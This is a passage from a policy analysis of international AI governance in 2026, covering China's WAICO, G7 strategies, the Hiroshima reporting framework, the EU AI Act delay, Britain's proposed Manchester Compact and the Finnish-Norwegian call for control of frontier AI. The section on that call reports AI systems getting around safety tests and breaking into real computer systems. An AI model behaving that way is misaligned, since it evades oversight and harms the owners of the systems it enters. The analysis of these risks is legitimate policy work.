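Chinese officials deny that they are building a rival to the UN. They point to the clause on convergence with the UN's work, and Guo said China would welcome more members. Membership is open to every state, subject to the Council's approval. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor whom Tao and Sun interviewed, describes China's approach to digital sovereignty as a balance between security and development.

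According to one contribution to the Atlantic Council's collection, China and other BRICS countries used to object to the domain-name body ICANN because they thought the United States controlled it. Other governments could now object that China controls WAICO, the AI organisation in Shanghai. China has a partial answer, because the other members can outvote it.

The evidence best supports the view that China wants both influence abroad and control at home. It works through the UN because it has many potential allies there and the texts the UN produces rarely restrict it. It founded WAICO because its own organisation can run projects, bring together suppliers and buyers, and set an agenda without waiting for the UN's other members. China also wants common rules, as long as they do not interfere too much in its domestic affairs.

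### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, three weeks before it ratified the WAICO agreement, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

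In August, before the draft appeared, Chatham House cited a *Financial Times* report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download the companies' model weights.

China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. This is a reasonable defence of a short list of restricted technologies, since China's 2023 Initiative called for action against the use of AI by terrorists and criminals. A long list would be harder to reconcile with the Initiative, which also opposed barriers in the AI supply chain and called for AI technology to be public. China would also be using export controls while condemning the United States for using them.

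The draft's exemption for online access matters most for the sovereignty argument. A ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese model controls it, while one that uses the model through an API depends on a company in China. The draft puts conditions on downloaded models, which give a country more independence, and leaves API access free of conditions.

Commercial pressure could push China in the same direction. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that companies cannot charge much for models that anyone can download, and that fierce competition is already reducing their profits. Companies may eventually want to keep their best models closed, whatever the government decides.

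Kimi K3's public release should exempt it from the controls, so WAICO members that have downloaded it can keep using it. But a stronger successor could need a licence, and members that had built their services on Kimi K3 would then have to wait for Beijing's decision.

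## How do the other G7 members and the European Union combine national ambition with common rules?

Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan also rely on American or Chinese AI, although they are rich and some have well-known AI companies, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Their strategies support domestic models and data centres so that these countries depend less on foreign suppliers. Their governments also want a say in the rules for American and Chinese systems, which their citizens will continue to use.

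### Five strategies and their international promises

The table compares the strategies in force in late 2026. Britain's plan dates from January 2025, so the table also includes what its government has promised since.

| Government and text | Bodies or partners it names | What it promises them | What it keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) and statements since September 2026 | Like-minded countries; since September 2026, the G20 | Computing partnerships; a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | Investment in British AI companies; the decision whether to pass an AI law |
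| Japan: AI Basic Plan (2025) | The Hiroshima AI Process | To lead international work on AI governance | A light domestic law without fines; support for Japanese models |
| Canada: AI for All (2026) | The G7, the Global Partnership on AI, the Sovereign Technology Alliance | Shared models, infrastructure and evaluation standards for allies | Domestic computing power; public stakes in AI companies |
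| France: third phase of the national AI strategy (2025) | The Paris AI summit | Support for open AI in the public interest | Data centres, research and French AI companies |
| EU: AI Continent Action Plan and International Digital Strategy (2025) | The UN, the G7 and the OECD | To promote shared rules and standards | The AI Act; European computing power |

Canada's strategy is the newest of these and expresses concern about dependence most openly. The Government of Canada describes AI as a field dominated by "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and the largest cloud companies. In response, it launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany in February 2026. Members are to use common AI models, share infrastructure and agree on how to evaluate AI systems. The strategy calls this a multilateral alliance, but it is for "aligned democracies", which makes it minilateral.

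The partnerships chapter of Canada's AI strategy does not mention the UN, the Hiroshima process or the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Canada signed in 2025. It lists partners in Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Middle East, but not the United States. Most of the funding the strategy specifies is for domestic use, including 500 million Canadian dollars for a fund that can take stakes in AI companies and 700 million for smaller firms' computing power. Canada's AI Safety Institute gets 50 million. CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* reports criticism that the strategy gave no further detail on laws against AI harms.

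Japan's domestic and international policies are more consistent with each other. Its 2025 AI law has no fines, and the international scheme it started is also voluntary. France has relied more on chairing international meetings. It hosted the Paris summit in 2025, and in 2026 it led the G7 and then called the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI.

British AI policy is changing faster than the published strategy. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has set up a taskforce to drive the country's overall AI strategy, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The government also plans to open its AI Economics Institute to cooperation with other G7 countries.

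The EU, unlike the other four, can make binding law, but it also wants to build its own AI industry. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products.

Germany has put over €3.5 billion into AI under its national strategy since 2018, according to a G7 roadmap on AI adoption. Italy runs the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which connects African innovators with G7 partners and companies, according to the Government of Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*.

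### How the Hiroshima AI Process works

The G7's main contribution to common rules is the Hiroshima AI Process. It has developed in four steps:

1. In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 published 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code asks them to test for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models against theft and help users recognise AI-generated content.
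2. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD tried out a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries.
3. The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. An organisation answers a structured set of questions about its policies, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD encourages participants to update their reports every year.
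4. The OECD then compares the reports. Its first analysis covered 25 of them, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

Each report is a company's own account of how it identifies and manages risks, responds to incidents and shares information. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a place on the OECD's list is neither an endorsement nor a certification. A reader can therefore learn that a company says it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, but not how good those tests are.

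A company that does not report pays no fine and can still sell its products in every G7 country. Its name is missing from a public list, which may matter to a customer or journalist who checks.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that initially committed to take part in the framework, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counted 25 organisations with published reports on 4 May 2026, the same number as in the OECD's first analysis.

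The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026 to attract more participants. The new questionnaire is simpler, covers agents, and has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use AI. The OECD also aligned it with other risk management systems, so companies can reuse work they have already done. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said this would particularly help small and medium-sized enterprises (OECD, 2026).

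More than 50 organisations promised to report under the new version. The list on the OECD's website includes ten of the original 13 companies, but not Google, Anthropic or the Japanese telecoms company NTT. Meta was not among the original 13 and is not on the new list. These companies may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

The update will probably bring more organisations into the scheme but add little information about the riskiest systems. A preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro are among those that promised to report. Their experience could help similar organisations, but a government worried about loss of control would learn more from a full set of reports from the dozen or so frontier AI companies.

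### Kananaskis and Évian

When Canada hosted the G7 at Kananaskis in June 2025, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity". It included a competition to speed up the use of AI in government and a roadmap to help smaller companies adopt it. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) criticised the leaders for giving so little attention to the most advanced models only two years after the G7 produced the Hiroshima code.

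Shamir and Khullar, analysts at the research organisation RAND Europe, argued that G7 countries were unusually well placed to act because they control most of the AI supply chain and already cooperate on security. They proposed joint research on evaluating dangerous capabilities, coordinated disclosure by AI companies, shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks and joint work on export controls. Canada and Britain agreed at the summit that their AI safety institutes would work together, but the agreement did not include the other G7 members.

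A year later, France invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders at Évian. The leaders discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about AI incidents, and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues report that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process, although the OECD had launched the new version less than three weeks earlier.

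The process can continue without the leaders' attention. The OECD runs the reporting, and in March 2026 the friends' group, which includes countries from outside the G7, adopted an action plan in Tokyo. But public pressure is almost the only thing that can make a company report, and the leaders missed a chance to add to it.

The most specific AI commitments at Évian concerned children. The leaders called on companies to design AI systems for the user's age, for example by adapting a chatbot's language, and called for coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also wanted to move from separate national regulations toward a harmonised framework among advanced economies. The G7 works by consensus, so the US government accepted this text despite its general preference for local rules. It appears more willing to accept common standards on a subject with broad support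 at home than on frontier AI as a whole.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe's AI convention goes further than the voluntary Hiroshima code. Each state that ratifies it would have to make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The state would also have to ensure that people whose rights an AI system seriously affects have enough information to challenge its use, and somewhere to complain. It would have to assess risks before and during use, and consider whether to ban certain uses.

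Governments can apply the convention's principles to other private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the principles directly, while Ukraine chose other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It has no court or fines of its own. Parties will report to each other at regular conferences.

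Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows how little this means so far:

| Who | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine | 15 | 0 |
| States outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay | 5 | 0 |
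| The EU, on behalf of its members | 1 | 1 |

The EU ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. France, Germany and Italy take part through the EU. The other four G7 states have signed the convention but not ratified it.

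Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to alainberset.ch, the website of the Council's secretary general. The EU counts toward the five but is not a member of the Council, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from members. Even if all four arrived before the end of December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027.

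Britain could help a great deal by ratifying the convention. It is a member of the Council of Europe, signed the convention on the first day, and wants other governments to accept common rules on AI. Ratifying would be an easy way to show that it is serious about such rules, though the convention is mainly about human rights and would do little about loss of control over AI.

### The EU puts off its own rules

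The EU has said it will carry out the convention's duties regarding private companies through the AI Act. But in the summer of 2026 it used the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules, to delay an important part of the Act. The duties for high-risk systems were moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

High-risk systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. Their developers will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Until December 2027, a company can sell a new hiring tool in the EU without meeting these requirements, although other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply. The EU did not delay most of the transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, or the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began a year earlier.

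The European Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. Without them, a small company might spend a lot on lawyers and still misinterpret the law.

Late standards are a good reason for a delay, but probably not the only one. Shamir and Khullar noted in June 2025 that the EU was already considering postponement and had withdrawn a proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Late standards do not explain that withdrawal. European leaders also worried that their companies were falling behind, and many blamed regulation.

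The delay weakens the EU's position abroad in two ways. Other governments considering similar laws have to wait longer to find out whether the AI Act works. Also, if the convention took effect in April 2027, the EU would be bound by it for eight months before the high-risk duties began. The EU could point to the parts of the Act already in force, but critics could easily cite the gap as an example of the EU promising more than it enforces.

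The EU still has the broadest AI law of any government in the G7, and a company that breaks it can face large fines, so it would be wrong to conclude that the EU has given up on binding rules. If it postpones the high-risk duties again in 2027, that will be much stronger evidence of a retreat.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain has moved toward common rules since February 2025, when it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. In September 2026, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for global standards on frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The same week, Canada and Germany joined a call by Norway and Finland for international control of AI, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*.

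On 30 November, Burnham gave more detail to a committee of MPs. He said that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human involvement, and that this could be a tipping point. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December, and he wants its members to sign a Manchester Compact at their summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

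- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and dangerous uses stay out of the wrong hands.

The second and third could become real commitments fairly easily. A text could specify how soon a company must report an incident and which experts get access to its models. The first is much harder, and the UN's scientific panel found no reliable way to achieve it for highly autonomous systems. A government can promise to require it, but may have no way of knowing whether a developer has done so. The fourth is too broad to check.

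Britain's best asset is its AI Security Institute, which has promised to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. This could persuade some governments to support the compact, since few can test a frontier model themselves.

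Domestic law is the weak point in Britain's approach. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, though some in Parliament want stronger oversight now. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thinks this overstates the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners but does not face a ban.

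Britain is asking other countries to support independent checks on AI that it does not require at home. There is a case for waiting to legislate, because most frontier developers are abroad and a British law might do little except discourage them from releasing products in Britain. But a short law on incident reporting and outside testing would make its request more credible and give negotiators a text to start from.

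The British government has not yet said exactly what it wants from the G20. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer from the Foreign Office on 27 November, says the government will set out its full priorities after the Miami summit. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists disagreement within the government among the obstacles, along with American reservations, Chinese ambitions and warnings from technology companies.

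### Keeping the United States inside

Defenders of the G7's cautious approach can argue that only voluntary texts keep the United States involved. Most of the companies the Hiroshima code is meant for are American, and some might stop taking part if the country left.

*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House official who said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. When G20 ministers met in North Carolina that month, they called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. The G20 statement promises voluntary partnerships, cooperation and knowledge sharing. The US government also prefers voluntary arrangements at home. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that rules out mandatory licensing and lets developers give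 the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release.

Still, a voluntary text does not guarantee American support. The United States refused to sign even the non-binding Paris declaration. The argument also does not rebut Shamir and Khullar, because everything they proposed at Kananaskis could have been voluntary. For example, the G7 could have asked its safety institutes to test models together without requiring anything of the companies.

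The Manchester Compact will probably have to be voluntary if Britain wants the United States to sign, but it can still be specific. A promise to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days would be more useful than a general commitment to human control, and outsiders could check whether companies kept it.

If Washington refuses even that, Britain could offer the text to willing countries outside the G20. The compact would lack the government with the most influence over frontier developers, but its signatories could require companies to meet its standards before selling in their markets. Each signatory, including Britain, would need a domestic law to do so.

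## What do countries without leading AI companies want from international bodies?

Few countries could make a frontier developer change a model by threatening to close their market, as the EU or a group of G7 members might. Most can only vote at the UN, sign appeals and choose between suppliers. Many of their governments object to a few companies and great powers making the decisions about AI, but they disagree about what should happen instead. Some want access to the technology and a say in its rules before anything else. Some want international control of the most capable models, and others would rather have no early rules. Several governments hold more than one of these positions.

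### Access and a say in the rules

The most detailed written case for access is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra that July. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but had only 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023, and supply met about a tenth of the continent's demand for data centre capacity. Two of the strategy's 15 action areas concern work beyond Africa, one on taking part in global AI governance and the other on partnerships that bring in money and technical help.

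The African Union gives mostly practical reasons for Africa's small role in international talks on AI. Most meetings take place in rich countries, where travel is expensive. African officials often don't hear about them in time or lack the technical knowledge to follow them, and many African experts have moved abroad. In response, the Union wants to train diplomats, use its seat in the G20, bring more AI meetings to Africa and agree on common African positions before major events.

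The strategy also calls for outside partners to help with data, computing power and skills. But it states that AI development in Africa should rely mainly on African governments and companies, because otherwise the continent would not control its own AI. Outside help is compatible with this independence if it pays for things that Africans will own. The strategy also proposes a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and calls for the African Union Commission to lead the continent's part in debates on existential risk.

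Africa's 54 UN members have more than a quarter of the votes in the General Assembly, so they would be influential if they agreed on a common position. They had not agreed on one in September 2026. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed an appeal for control of frontier AI, while Nigeria's vice president warned against paranoia.

In speeches collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), the prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo) both warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. DR Congo and South Africa also linked AI to their minerals, which give them some bargaining power because data centres need metals and DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt.

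Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that because AI will affect every country, it needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". A code that the G7 wrote alone would not meet this standard, however good its content. Rules from the UN's Global Dialogue would meet it, but the Dialogue has not written any.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, went further and claimed "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and plans for using them. Mottley wants a part in writing common rules, but Jaishankar's principle could also justify ignoring them. It resembles the American argument that AI governance has to be local, and shares its weakness against dangers that cross borders. India nonetheless signed a general declaration in support of multilateralism and UN reform, along with Barbados, Brazil, Kenya, the EU and others.

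### A close look at Brazil's plan

Brazil has asked for more representative global governance, mainly through BRICS. The group's leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI in 2025, when Brazil was chair (BRICS, 2025). The BRICS Policy Center's *Fact Sheet IA* (2025) lists cooperation among developing countries and a more democratic system of global AI governance among the shared aims.

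Brazil's national AI plan has mostly domestic aims. The government presented it in July 2024 and published the final version in June 2025. It promises about 23 billion reais (roughly US$4 billion) through 2028, according to LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice from Brazil's national laboratory for scientific computing. MCTI's *IA para o Bem de Todos*, a presentation by the science ministry, lists aims such as training workers, building language models in Portuguese and owning one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. The one international aim is a leading global role for Brazil, which it is to achieve through its own technology and "strategic" collaboration with other countries.

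The budget is even more focused on domestic priorities. In August 2025, MCTI assigned 13.8 billion reais, or 59% of the total, to innovation in business. Regulation and governance got 103 million, less than 0.5%. Of that, 40 million was for a national centre for algorithmic transparency, 12 million for an observatory that monitors AI in Brazil, and half a million for guides to responsible AI. Even if Brazil spent the rest of the governance money on diplomacy, diplomacy would get only about 0.2% of the plan's budget.

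Brazil's plan contains much more information about what the country wants to build than about what it wants from the UN. The small budget for international work does not prove that Brazil cares little about international rules, since diplomacy costs far less than supercomputers and the foreign ministry pays its own staff.

It is harder to establish how much money has followed. The ministry expected it to come from these sources:

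| Source | Billion reais, 2024–2028 |
|---|---|
| Loans from public funds and lenders | 12.72 |
| Grants from the national science fund | 5.57 |
| Other federal budget money | 2.90 |
| Private companies | 1.06 |
| State-owned companies | 0.43 |
| Other | 0.36 |

More than half of the plan consists of loans, which companies must choose to take out and later repay. The federal budget money was a projection that still had to be confirmed each year.

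An April 2025 list from the Brazilian government compares the planned cost of each action with the grants available from the science fund. The fund would cover the whole cost of the transparency centre, but only 120 million of the 600 million reais for keeping skilled people in Brazil. The largest item, 9.1 billion reais for AI in the government's industrial programme, had no grant from the fund. It may still go ahead on loans, but its size would then depend on how much companies borrow.

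There is no good evidence yet of how much computing power the plan has delivered. The supercomputer target also shifts over time, because a machine that would rank fifth today may rank lower by the time Brazil has built it.

Brazil has sought foreign help mainly from China. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI cooperation in May 2025, and Brazil joined the signatories of China's World AI Cooperation Organization a year later.

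### Have capacity-building promises been kept?

Governments ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultation before the Geneva Dialogue. The largest promises of such help remain far from delivery.

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding for AI capacity-building. Two years later, a UN fund for this purpose was still a proposal when DR Congo's prime minister told the General Assembly that she supported it.

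At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 49 countries endorsed the Africa Declaration on AI, which announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and a council to promote AI projects, according to The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape*. The promised fund is about 15 times the size of Brazil's plan, but less than a tenth of what the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

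An announcement of this kind does not establish who will pay. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality*, a commentary, argues that the fund will need public records of its investments and outside audits that politicians cannot influence. It also favours spending the money on shared computing centres, universities and research grants rather than prestige projects. These conditions are sensible and easier to set before the money arrives.

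The African Union's own strategy also proposes a regional fund for responsible AI and two conferences on financing between 2025 and 2030. It is too early to judge whether these promises will be kept. Companies and individual governments are offering more immediate help. In February 2026, the African Union (2026) signed a memorandum with Google that covers infrastructure and skills and is meant to strengthen Africa's "sovereign digital capacity". Google's support may well be useful, but it could make Africa more dependent on one supplier, as could help from the Chinese and American governments. China has offered about 5,000 training places, a commitment specific enough for outsiders to check.

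There is little evidence that poorer countries have received the large-scale funding they ask for at the UN. There is also too little evidence to say that donors have broken their word, partly because few promised a specific sum by a specific date. A good test would be to publish, for each promise, how much money has arrived, how many people have finished training and how many hours of computing time local researchers have used.

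### The call for control of frontier AI

Norway and Finland put safety first. In mid-September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained why he had been phoning other leaders. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. A week earlier, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had publicly warned about the speed of AI development.

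On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that have got around safety tests and broken into real computer systems. It has three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
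2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The best figure for the call's supporters on 21 September 2026 is 20 countries plus the European Commission. The list of names from the launch has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the Commission, which matches the count in the official announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa,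 Asia and Australia* (2026) also gave 21. The reporters probably counted Finland twice, because both its president and its prime minister signed. Another country may also have joined overnight, since the call remains open to new supporters.

Eleven of the 20 are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and South Africa had signed the agreement on China's organisation two months earlier, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two. The second demand, on expertise for every region, may have helped persuade them.

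The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. This is a serious gap because American and Chinese companies build most of the models that the signatories want to test.

The wording also has gaps. The call directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory. It does not specify who would set the capability thresholds or what states would have to do once a model crossed one. It calls on UN members only to "explore" the new institution, which they could do for years. These gaps probably made it easier for such different governments to sign.

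According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), Finland, other governments and several large AI companies promised in Paris on 9 November to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn each other when something serious goes wrong. This covers parts of the first two demands, though a pledge is weaker than a mandatory test.

Norway's government is also working on a new AI safety strategy, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026). Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it leads digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. The region's ministers are also worried about access. *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) reports that they adopted a joint statement on relying too heavily on a few digital suppliers.

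### When pacing becomes gatekeeping

Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but warned, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

His worry is understandable. If the leading AI powers agreed that nobody could train a model above a certain size without a licence, companies that already had such models could keep using and improving their products, while a developer in Pakistan would need permission to start. If the same powers also decided who could use the strongest models, other countries would depend on them for access as well. A rule that everyone had accepted for safety would then protect the lead of the countries already ahead.

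Other countries already lost access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, when the US government restricted them. MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* reports that the EU responded by calling for cooperation on developing frontier AI. The models can find and help fix software security flaws, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out, so losing them could leave a country more exposed to attack.

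This example supports only part of Dar's argument. The United States acted alone, without any international agreement on pacing, so staying out of such agreements would not have protected anyone. Common rules could even help if they limited a government's freedom to cut others off. But the Finnish and Norwegian call includes no such limit. It promises every region access to expertise and evaluation, but not to the models or the chips that run them.

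Countries could also try to build frontier models together. According to Uppsala University (2026), a country without such models can accept dependence on foreign ones, or limit their use and risk falling behind. The university describes a memo recommending that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", avoid this choice by pooling their computing power, energy, data and researchers.

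In *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development*, the Paris Peace Forum argues that pooling resources to develop advanced AI is feasible, even though the EU has only 5% of global AI computing power. It cites more than €20 billion for European computing centres and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the money is a small fraction of what American companies spend in a year, and the 87 include people who have already moved to American laboratories. Pooling would also do little for Pakistan unless the members let poorer countries join.

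### Türkiye's proposal for a UN convention

On 22 September, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the General Assembly that a common legal framework for AI was long overdue and urged governments to move faster toward a UN convention. His foreign minister had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, but a convention would go further because it would bind every state that ratified it.

A majority in the UN General Assembly can start treaty talks even when major powers object, as it did with the cybercrime treaty. In December 2019, the Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin work on that treaty, although the United States and the EU were opposed. It adopted the text in December 2024, and 40 states have to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. If talks on an AI convention began in 2027 and took as long, governments would have a text in 2032.

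A convention would meet Mottley's demand that every country help write the rules. It would be poorly suited to regulating specific models, which companies replace every few months, but it could set lasting duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The United States and China could decline to join, and without them the convention would have little effect on how companies build the most capable models, though members could still apply it to AI sold or used in their territory.

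### Argentina and Nigeria resist early rules

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejects the idea behind all these proposals. He told the General Assembly on 23 September that government control over AI would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate AI before problems appear, and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents.

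This is partly a bid for investment. Argentina cannot match American spending on AI, but it can offer companies lighter rules and lower taxes. The advantage may not last, because other countries can make the same offer. If the promise on liability caps what a company owes when its AI agent causes harm, the people harmed will have to bear the remaining losses.

Nigeria's argument is about lost opportunities. Delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, Vice President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but also expected it to improve health care, education and farming. For a country with too few doctors and teachers, a delay in using AI can also do harm. This is a good argument against broad restrictions on everyday AI, but a weaker one against safety tests for a handful of frontier models,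 which would not affect most uses.

Nigeria and Argentina also differ in which international texts they sign. Nigeria signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in February 2025, while the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) does not list Argentina among the signatories. Neither country signed the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch. But even Argentina did not join the United States in voting against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026.

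## What can the United States and China still agree on, in APEC and between themselves?

The United States and China accepted several joint texts on AI in 2025 and 2026 as members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), and in September 2026 they agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. However, neither country joined the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, and each is recruiting other countries into its own AI group.

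### Why both governments accept APEC

APEC has promoted trade and growth around the Pacific since 1989. Its 21 members call themselves economies rather than states, so Hong Kong and Taiwan can take part alongside China. Members decide by consensus, and nothing they adopt is binding.

APEC's lack of binding authority suits both governments. The United States rejects global authority over AI, and APEC has none over American companies. China wants international rules to leave its domestic controls alone, and no APEC member can require it to change what Chinese chatbots may generate.

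Consensus also lets either government remove a sentence it dislikes or block the whole text. In 2018, APEC leaders met in Papua New Guinea during the trade war between the United States and China and could not agree on a declaration, so the host issued a statement in his own name. According to Scoop's *Issued by Chair of the 26th APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2018), most members accepted all of it, and a few had other views on "a couple of sentences". An agreed APEC text is therefore a good guide to what Washington and Beijing can both tolerate.

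### The AI Initiative for 2026–2030

APEC's leaders adopted their first AI Initiative in Gyeongju, South Korea, in 2025. APEC lists three aims for it: economic growth through AI innovation, wider participation through cooperation and training, and investment in the data centres, networks and energy that AI needs.

The actions are modest. Members are free to review how ready they are for AI, compare policies, and train officials, workers and small businesses. The leaders also welcomed an Asia-Pacific AI Center that South Korea will pay for and run. Officials will check progress every year and hold a final review in 2030. Because the Initiative sets no numerical targets, the reviewers can list what members have done but not judge whether it was enough.

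The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the Initiative. The closest wording is a promise to keep improving AI's "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability". "Standards" appears only in the phrase "living standards". The leaders do not name the UN, but they say their work complements that of "appropriate specialized international organizations". China can read this phrase as including the UN, while the word "appropriate" lets the United States decide which organisations qualify.

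The Initiative does not mention military AI, chips or export controls, the subjects that most divide the two governments. The leaders simply acknowledge that members take "different approaches to their respective AI policies".

### The July 2026 statements

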